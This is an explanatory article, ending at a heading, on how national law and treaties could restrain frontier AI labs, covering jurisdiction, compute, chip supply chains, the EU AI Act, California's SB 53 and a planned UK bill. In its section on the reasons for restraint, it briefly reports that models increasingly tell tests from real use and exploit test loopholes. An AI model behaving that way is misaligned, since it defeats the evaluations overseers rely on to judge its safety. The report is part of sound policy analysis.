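# National limits on frontier AI labs and how countries could coordinate them

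## Frontier AI labs and the countries that host them

A frontier AI lab is a company or state body that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Some people want governments to place restraints on these labs, meaning binding rules that can delay, condition, cap or forbid a lab's development or use of a model. A duty merely to disclose information is not a restraint. A government can impose restraints only within its jurisdiction, which is its legal power to make and enforce rules for a person or activity. As of December 2026, no treaty in force caps frontier AI development, so a limit on any one lab has to come from national law, and a limit on all of them would require compatible laws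 in several countries.

### What a state can take hold of

A state can act on five things that go into or come out of a lab: staff, chips and data centres, model weights, money, and customers.

A government can order a lab's staff to stop work if they are on its territory. More AI researchers and developers live in the United States than in any other country, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's HAI institute. But the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017.

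Labs do their computing on specialised chips in large data centres, and other companies often own the chips. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent computing power from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, while Google and Meta mostly own theirs. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre from a competitor, xAI. A government can therefore restrict a lab by regulating the company that rents it computing power. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. However, a rule aimed at chips would affect many others besides the labs, because the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's total at that date.

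A model's weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. Staff and data centres are slow to move, but weights are a computer file, and a copy can cross a border without customs officers noticing.

Frontier AI labs need a lot of money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), surveys the evidence with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. It puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and finds that training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A lab's total computing bill is far larger than the cost of one training run. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on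 compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

Part of that money comes from customers, who live in many countries. A country with paying users but no lab of its own still has one source of leverage, since it can close its market. The strength of that leverage depends on the size of the market and where the lab earns its revenue. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, so losing a given foreign market would affect the two groups quite differently.

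### Training compute, and what happens after training

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Take a chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Ten thousand such chips running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) could perform at most

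10¹⁵ × 10⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so they run below their top speed. If they average 40% of it, the training run in the example uses about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about 350 times the threshold in Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026), which counts models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. Training at that scale costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

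Lawmakers like training compute because they can use it to set a compute threshold, above which a rule applies. Outsiders can also estimate it when a lab doesn't disclose it, which is increasingly common. Epoch AI, whose figures Stanford HAI uses, calculates it from the hardware and its running time, as above, or from the model's design and the amount of training data. Where neither method works, it compares the model's test scores with those of models whose training compute it knows. But training compute is an incomplete measure of capability, because labs now gain much of their improvement by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, which the training total doesn't include.

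Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the lab trains a model on enormous quantities of text and other data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, with less computing and more human labour. The lab can then deploy the model internally, so that only its own staff use it, perhaps to write code or run experiments. It can deploy the model externally, so that customers send requests over the internet while the weights stay on machines that the lab or its cloud company controls. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight".

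What a rule can prevent depends on when in this sequence it takes effect. A rule that takes effect at public release does not cover models still in internal use, and Bengio and colleagues report that leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell. A rule that applies only after publication comes too late for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot recall the copies. External release without open weights is the easiest case for a regulator, because the lab can still change the model, restrict who uses it or switch it off.

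### Where the labs and their machines are

The United States and China host nearly all of the leading labs. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. OpenAI produced 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. The count is a rough guide because "notable" is a broader class than "frontier", people choose the models by hand, and a model counts for a country if at least one author works at an institution there.

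The gap between the United States and China is much wider in computing power than in models. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production records that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The largest sites are also American. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks a campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee at 946 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The site figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and one in five may be off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order of the first three could easily be wrong. Errors of that size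 would not close the gap with China, where Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

Data centres depend on a supply chain with very few firms. Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips and leave the manufacturing to others. A factory prints the circuits onto silicon with machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and other plants package each processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures the concentration of each step with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and United States agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The use of frontier models scores only about 1,150, roughly the same as a market with nine equal competitors. High-bandwidth memory scores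 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100, and EUV machines 10,000.

| Step | Firms | Home of the firms | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, then chiefly Google and Amazon | United States | Nvidia: over 60% of total AI compute | Stanford HAI |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | Almost every leading AI chip | Stanford HAI |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Close to 90% | Akimitsu |
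| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea (two), United States | Essentially all | Akimitsu |
| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands | All | Akimitsu |

TrendForce reported in July that ASML expected to ship around 65 of its standard EUV machines in 2026. That is the world's entire supply of them for the year. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how states might enforce an international AI agreement, argues that there are so few factories and suppliers that inspectors could feasibly follow every new AI chip from the production line to the data centre.

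Akimitsu's low score for model use measures competition among firms, but what matters for restraining labs is the number of governments with authority over them. A dozen providers may compete vigorously and still be subject to two governments.

China is the only country trying to build most of this chain at home, and it remains far behind. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. American export controls deny China advanced foreign equipment and memory, and smugglers fill part of the gap. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that by the end of 2025 they had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips, about a third of all the AI compute in China, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million chips. These numbers will date quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and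 TSMC has begun to manufacture in the United States.

### Why people want labs restrained, and why others object

One reason for restraint is misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

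A second worry is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence from before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time were not capable enough for this to happen. They also found that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, which weakens the evidence for such a judgement.

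AI could also speed up its own development. A lab can use a finished model to help build the next one, and Bengio and colleagues say this could accelerate progress dramatically before 2030. Major legislation typically takes years. If AI advances faster than that, a government that waits for clear proof of danger may end up with rules written for models that are no longer in use.

Binding rules may be needed because labs often lack sufficient reason to be careful on their own. A lab bears only part of the harm its model does to strangers, and if it delays a release for more testing, it can lose customers to a lab that goes ahead.

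Opponents of restraint argue that a rule that delays a dangerous model also delays its benefits. The same models help researchers, programmers and teachers, and in some simulated settings they diagnose illness more accurately than physicians. Governments increasingly regard AI as economically and strategically important, and opponents warn that a country that slows its own labs may let another take the lead. They also object to the power this would give the state, because officials who can halt a training run can also favour a friendly company or keep the strongest models for the army and the police.

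An international agreement would affect these objections differently. Falling behind becomes much less of a concern if rivals accept the same limits and keep to them. The loss of benefits grows, because no other lab would supply what the restrained labs held back. The concern about state power may also grow if the agreement gives every participating government the same new controls.

### Harms that cross borders, rules that stop at them

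Suppose a California lab trains a model in Indiana, on chips that a Taiwanese company made with Dutch machines. The lab sells access to a firm in Kenya, and someone there uses the model to break into the computers of a hospital in Brazil. The harm falls on Brazil, but Brazilian officials have no authority to enter the data centre in Indiana, and Brazilian law did not govern whether or how the lab tested the model before selling access to it.

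Bengio and colleagues note that companies build AI systems in one jurisdiction and deploy them in others, so harm may occur in a country that had no part in building them. When states do not coordinate, they find it harder to deal with such spillovers, and companies can locate their activities where the rules are weaker, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. Some governments also lack the expertise to supervise a lab. Incompatible national standards can split the market or undermine other countries' safety measures.

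Bengio and colleagues describe the drawbacks of coordination as well as its benefits. States give up some sovereignty and some freedom to adapt rules to their own institutions. They also lose the chance to learn from one another's experiments. Negotiations among countries with different values can drag on. Bengio and colleagues leave open when the benefits outweigh these drawbacks and what form coordination should take.

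Chinese institutions describe the risks in similar terms. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written by Renmin University of China and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, calls the risks partly cross-border and asks all parties to act together. Both of the main host countries have experts who see the problem this way, which helps somewhat but commits neither government to anything.

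The states most exposed to harm from frontier AI are mostly not the ones able to prevent it. Almost every country has people who use frontier models or could be harmed by them, but the United States and China host nearly all of the leading labs. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands have power over the supply of chips. That power is strong but imprecise, because using it affects every buyer of AI chips and does little about models that labs have already trained. Most other governments can keep a model out of their own market but cannot stop a lab abroad from training it.

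## When a lab falls within a country's jurisdiction

A state can make rules for a person or activity only if it has a recognised link to that person or activity, which lawyers call a ground of jurisdiction. Several states can have grounds of jurisdiction over the same lab at once. The four grounds that matter most for frontier AI are activity on the state's territory, the company's nationality, effects within the state, and sales into its market.

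### The four grounds

Territory is the least disputed basis for jurisdiction. A state may regulate whatever happens within its borders, no matter who does it, so American law applies to a Chinese engineer in San Francisco and to a Canadian-owned data centre in Texas.

A country can also regulate companies that have its nationality, wherever they operate. In the Barcelona Traction case of 1970, a dispute over which state could bring a claim on a company's behalf, the International Court of Justice determined the company's nationality by its country of incorporation and registered office, not by its shareholders. A lab's foreign subsidiary can therefore have a different nationality from the lab itself. States sometimes get around this by regulating foreign companies based on who controls them. American sanctions on Iran, for example, extend to foreign companies that Americans own or control.

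Jurisdiction based on effects at home is more contested. In 1945 an American appeals court applied United States competition law to an agreement that aluminium producers had made abroad, because they meant it to affect American imports and it did. Other governments objected to this approach for decades. The European Union's highest court accepted a version of it in 2017, for conduct with foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU. The approach is difficult to apply to frontier AI because almost every country could claim that a widely used model affects it, and the clearest effects appear only after the harm has occurred.

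A government can also set conditions on products sold in its market, including how they are made. California bans the sale of pork from farms that confine breeding pigs in very small pens, wherever the farm is, and the United States Supreme Court upheld the ban in 2023. A government could similarly bar a model from its market unless the lab had tested it during training. But a lab can avoid such a rule by staying out of that market.

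### Making a rule and enforcing it

A state can make rules for events in places where it has no power to enforce them. The classic case began in 1926, when the French steamer Lotus hit a Turkish ship on the high seas and eight people died. Turkey arrested the French officer of the watch after the Lotus docked in Constantinople, and France objected. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled for Turkey. It held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. Turkey could try the officer because he had sailed into a Turkish port. The court also left states wide freedom to apply their laws at home to events elsewhere. Most lawyers now think that freedom is narrower and expect a real link between the state and the event, such as one of the four above, but the limit on enforcement still stands.

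Brazil could make it a crime for anyone, anywhere, to release a model that helps people break into Brazilian hospitals. Brazilian police could then arrest a lab's director visiting Rio, and a Brazilian court could seize the lab's money in a São Paulo bank. But the police would still need American permission to enter the lab's data centre in Indiana, and American officials would decide whether to grant any Brazilian request for evidence or extradition.

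| Part of the lab | Usual grounds for a rule | What a state can do alone | What it cannot reach alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Territory; the person's nationality | Order people on its soil to stop work, and prosecute them | Staff abroad, until they travel |
| Chips and data centres | Territory; nationality of the owner or cloud company | Inspect, seize or disconnect machines on its soil | Machines abroad, except by pressure on their owner or supplier |
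| Model weights | Territory, where a machine there holds a copy; nationality of the lab | Order the lab to secure or delete its copies | Copies that others hold abroad |
| Money | Territory, where the bank is there; nationality of the investor | Freeze accounts, collect fines, forbid investment | Funds and investors elsewhere |
| Customers | Sale into the market; effects at home | Ban sales and penalise domestic buyers | Training, internal use and sales elsewhere |

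A lab's home state usually has jurisdiction over something in every row of the table. A country that only buys access to models has jurisdiction over what is in the last row and perhaps one of the lab's bank accounts. The United States also has some power over money held abroad, because most large dollar payments pass through American banks.

### Machines abroad, rented machines and machines in orbit

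These grounds become harder to apply when the company and its computers are in different places. If an American company trains a model in a data centre in Abu Dhabi, the United Arab Emirates has territorial jurisdiction and could cut the power. The United States has jurisdiction over the company and over any engineers who direct the training from California. It can also attach conditions to the export licences for American chips. The United States could therefore order the company to stop training, and punish it for refusing, without sending anyone into the data centre. But an American inspector would need the Emirati government's consent to count the chips, which it might have given in advance as a condition of receiving them.

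The United States has less leverage if an Emirati company owns the machines, employs the engineers and holds a copy of the weights. An order to the American partner might then not stop any work, and Washington would be left with only its control over future chip supplies.

If a Chinese lab rents chips in Virginia, the training happens on American soil, so the United States can regulate it even though the lab and its staff are in China. The easiest way is through the cloud company, which can end the rental at once if it knows who the customer is. But a lab can hide behind a reseller or a shell company. California's SB 1047, a frontier AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made operators of large computing clusters identify such customers. Ending the rental also doesn't stop the lab from using partly trained copies of the model that it has already downloaded. If the same lab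 rented from an American cloud company in Malaysia, three countries would have grounds for jurisdiction: Malaysia over the site, the United States over the cloud company, and China over the lab.

Companies have begun to test AI chips on satellites, and a data centre in orbit would be on no state's territory. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that has a space object on its registry keeps jurisdiction and control over it, much as a state does over a ship that flies its flag. The treaty also makes each state responsible for its own companies' space activities and requires it to authorise and supervise them.

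An operator looking for a lenient registry would have less choice than a shipowner. Under the Registration Convention of 1975, only a launching state may register a space object. A launching state is one that launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If a Luxembourg company paid for a launch from Florida, the United States would qualify, and Luxembourg might too if it counted as having procured the launch. If both qualified, they would have to agree on which of them would register the object.

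Computers in orbit are hard to inspect or unplug, so enforcement would depend on things on Earth: the operator's staff, its bank accounts, the ground stations that send commands and receive data, and the licence for the next launch. The United States would keep most of its power over an orbital data centre that still relied on American engineers and rockets.

### How three laws define their reach

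The EU's AI Act of 2024 bases jurisdiction mainly on whether a company supplies the EU market. *Article 2* covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on that market, wherever the company is based. The Act reaches further for AI systems, which combine a model with the software people need to use it. It also covers organisations in the EU that use these systems, and foreign providers and users if the system's output is used in the EU.

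The output clause is meant to stop companies from avoiding the law by running a system abroad. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) gives the example of an EU company that hires a foreign contractor to recruit staff. If the contractor uses an AI system for the job, that system has to comply with the Act. The same work notes that it may be hard to tell whether a machine or a person produced a given result, which would make the clause hard to enforce. Enforcement is somewhat easier against foreign providers that have an authorised representative in the EU, because European officials then have someone within reach to question. Mondaq's *A Practical Guide to the Extraterritorial Reach of the AI Act* describes the representative's role as crucial.

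Article 2 also excludes AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, as well as research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. The Act therefore gives the EU little basis for halting a training run as such. But Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* that once the Act covers a model, the provider must assess serious risks throughout the model's life, including its development. A lab that plans to sell in Europe therefore has to consider this duty during training. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended other parts of Article 2 but left the main grounds for jurisdiction unchanged.

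California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, identifies developers by the models they train, regardless of where they train them. According to the National Law Review, a "frontier developer" is any person who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The strictest requirements apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

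Neither test mentions California. In practice, the state's reach depends on the United States Constitution, which allows a court to act only if the company has a sufficient connection to the state. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google clearly do, because their headquarters are there. The state's Attorney General enforces the law, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which carries the official summary. A Chinese lab that did no business in California could fit the definition and still be beyond the Attorney General's reach.

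SB 53 applies to a lab earlier than the AI Act does, because the lab only has to begin training a model. The law's compute threshold could still miss a dangerous model. In findings reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledged that smaller developers' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation may then be necessary.

SB 1047 also defined its scope by training, but it used the cost of the model instead of the revenue of the company. According to a California State Assembly analysis, one version of the bill would, from 2027, have covered models whose training compute exceeded a level set by a new state office and whose training cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud computing. Because the bill used market prices, a lab could not have avoided the limit by training somewhere with subsidised chips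 or electricity. A later Assembly analysis calls SB 53 "much narrower" than SB 1047 and describes it as a light-touch law built on transparency. SB 53 is narrower mostly in what it requires, since neither text was limited to training inside California.

### Models that a lab uses but never sells

If a lab keeps a model for internal use, governments that base their jurisdiction on market activity lose most of their jurisdiction over it. This could soon matter in practice. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, reports that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. People at both companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety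 requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Labs have long used models internally before selling them. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. A frontier model that never goes on sale, however, would be new.

SB 53 expressly covers internal use, requiring large developers to assess the catastrophic risks such use creates and send summaries to the state. According to Pistillo, it is an open question whether the AI Act covers internal use too. The Act applies when a provider puts an AI system into service, which it defines to include supplying the system "for own use in the Union". A lab that gives an internal coding agent to its staff in Dublin is arguably putting that agent into service.

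The Act's rules for general-purpose models may apply even if the provider never sells the model. They take effect only once a provider places the model on the market, but Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as on the market once its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Pistillo considers this the more persuasive argument. A model can do little work inside a company until engineers connect it to tools, data and computers, which turns it into a system. The European Commission's guidelines also list use in "internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market.

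Two exemptions in the EU AI Act could still exclude models that a lab uses only internally. Recital 97 exempts a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Article 2 excludes systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads the research exclusion narrowly, so it would not cover a lab using one model to develop the next commercial one. But the boundary is blurred, because a general discovery about training may end up in a product a year later. The exemption for internal processes looks weak, because a lab whose internal model writes much of the code for its public models would struggle to argue that this work is not essential to them.

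Even on the broadest reading, the Act applies only if there is some link to the EU, such as staff there who use the system or its output. A lab could avoid that link by keeping the system and its output in California, but this might be hard if it wanted to earn money from the model. Mills reports that some people expect companies to keep their strongest models in-house and offer outsiders products based on them, in science, mathematics and business. Such products might count as output used in the EU, which would restore some European jurisdiction.

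If labs kept their models for internal use only, some governments would lose more power than others. The United States and China would keep their power over the staff, machines and companies on their soil. A country whose only leverage was its market would have to claim jurisdiction based on a model's effects within its borders, and it might know nothing about the model until those effects appeared.

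### The planned British bill

The United Kingdom is a useful test of how far a country's jurisdiction over AI labs should extend, because it has a large market and strong technical expertise but few frontier labs of its own. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, records that the Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the most powerful models. After winning the election that July, Labour repeated the aim in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans.

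*International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, December 2024) presents the conclusions of an expert meeting at Oxford on how to write that law. Caputo and colleagues argue that it must cover foreign firms, because developers are scattered around the world and models and their effects cross borders easily. A bill limited to British companies would miss most of the risk. They also see an economic benefit in making foreign frontier developers responsible for safety, because British start-ups could then build on their models with less to worry about.

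Caputo and colleagues suggest that British law cover only developers whose systems might do Britain "substantial and foreseeable" harm, rather than every lab in the world. British officials would accept credible assurances about these developers from foreign regulators where possible, but keep a power to prevent harm directly in an emergency. They also hope for a "London Effect", in which foreign companies and governments copy a good British rule without Britain having to impose it.

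The proposed limit resembles the effects test in competition law, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose model. A cartel's product and market are known, whereas a lab can foresee that some customers will misuse its model but can't easily say whether the harm will fall on Britain or how large it will be. Relying on foreign regulators also assumes that the lab's home state has a regulator with the power to examine the lab and the willingness to share what it finds. Otherwise, Britain would depend on its emergency power, which is strong only at home. Officials could block a service in Britain or give orders to Google DeepMind's staff in London, but they could not switch off a model in Indiana.

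As of early December 2026, the UK government has not introduced the bill. *From Turing to Tomorrow* suggests that one reason for the early delay was fear of losing investment, particularly from American companies that could easily invest elsewhere. In September, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support an MP's bill to ban superintelligent AI but were exploring narrower national security measures. A month later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

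*Guardrails for growth*, published by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, finds that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI. It lists ten gaps, including weak controls on internal deployment and no power to halt a release. The committee describes most of the leading developers as "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". That fairly describes Britain's power over their headquarters, but it understates what Britain could do about their sales and staff in the country.

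Prime Minister Andy Burnham answered questions from senior MPs on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives his central demand as an agreement between nations that humans must always keep control of AI. In the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), he offers four principles, on control, transparency, independent verification and public benefit, as the start of a discussion for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

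### When two states give conflicting orders

Two states that each have good grounds for jurisdiction over a lab may both regulate it. International law has no general rule that ranks territory, nationality and the market as grounds. Usually the lab can comply with both states by following the stricter rule. If the United States permits a training run and the EU forbids the sale of the resulting model, the company can obey both by not selling the model in the EU, though it loses revenue. The United States Supreme Court reasoned this way in a 1993 case about London insurers. British law permitted their conduct but did not require it, so they could have obeyed American law too.

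A lab faces a true conflict of laws only when one state requires what another forbids. Limits on development will seldom cause such a conflict, because laws rarely oblige a lab to train a model. Conflicts are more likely over sharing information or supplying models. European officials might demand test results that the US government treats as secret. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval, so a Chinese lab might break the law at home by answering a foreign investigator. One government might also order a lab to withdraw a model that another government's armed forces had ordered it to keep running.

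A judge facing such a conflict may weigh the two states' interests and decline to enforce an order, or may reduce the penalty because foreign law left the company no choice. Governments can also agree in advance how to handle these conflicts. An agreement in force since 2022 lets British and American investigators request certain data directly from companies in the other country.

Some governments pass blocking statutes, which forbid companies to obey particular foreign laws. The EU adopted one in 1996 against certain American sanctions and extended it in 2018, when the United States restored its sanctions on Iran. Many large European companies left Iran anyway, because they feared losing access to American customers and banks more than they feared a penalty at home. A frontier lab with its headquarters, staff and computers in the United States would have even stronger reasons to obey the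 American government. If a smaller country's order contradicted an American one, the lab would probably leave that country's market and keep training models in the United States.

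## What could oblige a government to restrain its labs

The United States and China have the jurisdiction to restrain most frontier labs, but jurisdiction alone does not oblige them to do so. Nobody has legal grounds to complain when a government chooses not to regulate, unless it has a duty to. It would owe that duty to someone, perhaps its own citizens or another state, who could object if it did nothing.

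A government's duty to restrain its labs could come from a domestic statute, a treaty, human rights law or customary international law, the unwritten rules that states generally follow because they regard them as binding. None clearly obliges the United States or China to delay, cap or forbid frontier development today. They do give some support to a weaker duty to find out what the labs are doing and supervise them.

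### Duties in domestic law

A legislature can impose a duty on its own government and let the courts enforce it. Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 requires a minister to ensure that the country's net emissions fall to a fixed level by 2050, and to prepare policies that will meet interim limits. Campaigners sued, and the High Court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that ministers had adopted plans without meeting the Act's requirements, so the government had to write new ones. Parliament could pass a similar AI law requiring a minister to refuse permission for a training run unless the lab had passed certain tests.

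Whether a statute can oblige a government to act depends heavily on its wording. In 2007 the United States Supreme Court considered a law that required the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate any air pollutant from cars that it judged dangerous. The agency had declined to regulate greenhouse gases, partly for reasons of foreign policy. The court ruled that the agency had to base its decision on whether the gases were dangerous. But since a 1985 case, American judges have presumed that agencies may choose whom to pursue, so they rarely order an agency to enforce a rule against a particular company. An American statute could therefore make an agency write rules for frontier labs more easily than it could make the agency enforce them.

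Current AI laws mostly impose duties on labs and give officials powers they don't have to use. Under California's SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue a lab for penalties, and the law doesn't require him to. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission "may" ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Act is stricter with the EU's member states, which must set up national authorities to enforce much of it. If a state fails to do so, the Commission can take it to the EU's highest court, which can eventually fine it.

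The main weakness of a domestic duty is that the legislature can repeal it. Another country that restrains its own labs because it expects the duty to last has no say in the repeal.

### Effort and outcome

International lawyers distinguish an obligation of conduct, a duty to make a required effort, from an obligation of result, a duty to bring about a stated outcome. A state that made the required effort but failed to prevent the harm would meet an obligation of conduct but breach an obligation to achieve that result.

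Suppose a country passes a law that forbids anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP without a licence. It then hires no inspectors, and a lab trains such a model without applying. Whether the country has broken a treaty depends on what the treaty asked for:

- If the treaty required it to pass a licensing law, it has complied. This is an obligation of result, and the law is the result.
- If the treaty required it to ensure that no unlicensed training took place, it is in breach. This is also an obligation of result, and the country would be in breach even if it had hired a thousand inspectors and the lab had deceived them all.
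- If the treaty required it to take reasonable steps against unlicensed training, it is in breach because it took none after passing the law. This is an obligation of conduct, so with the thousand inspectors the country would probably have complied.

A state's effort is usually judged by due diligence, the standard of care it must show in preventing harm from activities under its control. In 2010 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' main court, decided a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on their shared river. It held that due diligence requires a state both to adopt rules and to be vigilant in enforcing them.

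In the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), on states' duties over climate change, the judges warned against drawing too sharp a line between obligations of conduct and obligations of result, and against assuming that either is always more demanding. The Paris Agreement contains both. Each party must submit a national plan, which is an obligation of result, and then do its best to carry it out, which is an obligation of conduct.

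The same mixture would suit frontier AI. Other governments can easily see whether a country has a licensing law and a regulator, but they would find it harder to judge whether the regulator is trying, because they would need to know its budget, its staff and the cases it chose not to pursue.

### Treaties that make states pass laws

The clearest models of an international duty to pass domestic laws come from weapons control. In early 2004, the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan's private trade in nuclear technology became public. A factory in Malaysia had made centrifuge parts for Libya's weapons programme, and Malaysia had no comprehensive law on such exports. That April, the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to pass and enforce "appropriate effective" laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.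 It also requires states to control related materials and exports. Malaysia passed a strategic trade law in 2010.

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids states to do. The party must make such acts crimes, apply that criminal law to its nationals abroad, and set up a national authority. It must also report its measures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has its own inspectors. The much shorter Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each party to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent the development and possession of biological weapons under its jurisdiction, but lets the party decide which measures are necessary.

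| Instrument | Who must act | Who follows up | How fully states complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1540 (2004) | Every UN member | A committee of the Security Council | 129 states had filed a first report by April 2006, 18 months after the deadline; about 185 of 193 had by 2022 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VII (in force 1997) | 193 parties | OPCW | About a third of parties had laws covering all the main subjects in 2003, and about three-fifths by 2020, when nearly a fifth still reported none |
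| Biological Weapons Convention, Article IV (in force 1975) | Almost 190 parties | A small support unit without inspectors | In recent years a little over half of parties have filed the voluntary-format annual reports; nobody officially counts adequate laws |

These figures mostly measure paperwork, since a state can satisfy the reporting duty under Resolution 1540 with a report that reveals large gaps in its laws. But many of the states without chemical weapons laws have little chemical industry, so the gaps may matter less than one would expect from the totals. A count of compliant states would be even less informative for frontier AI, because most frontier development would continue as before if 190 countries passed perfect laws and the United States and China did not.

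Delay would also be a bigger problem for AI. The United States joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 and enacted its main criminal statute on biological weapons in 1990. That 15-year gap did little damage because hardly any private group could make such weapons, but a similar delay would be far too long for a technology that changes as quickly as frontier AI.

The Soviet Union was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention from the start, yet it secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Laws against private weapon-makers do not stop a government from breaking the rules itself. An AI treaty modelled on Resolution 1540, which targets non-state actors, could similarly leave out a lab run by the army or an intelligence agency.

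The Security Council could in theory bind every country at once by adopting a resolution on AI similar to Resolution 1540. But the United States and China can each veto its resolutions, so the Council could not impose rules on either country's labs over that government's objection. The two could still agree to rules for other countries' labs. Resolution 1540 was also easier to accept because all five permanent members wanted to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, whereas frontier labs are companies that their governments often want to succeed.

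States have so far promised much less than some proposed AI treaties would require. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in 2024. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI's risks, but criticises it for not specifically addressing the risk of human extinction. Each party must assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but need not adopt one. The convention also lets parties exempt their national security activities and generally excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use.

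American courts might be unable to enforce even a strong treaty. In 2008 the United States Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to obey an International Court of Justice judgment about Mexican prisoners, because neither the treaties behind it nor any act of Congress had made it binding in domestic courts. A treaty on frontier labs would therefore need a clause like Article VII, and Congress would have to act on it.

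### The duty to prevent harm across borders

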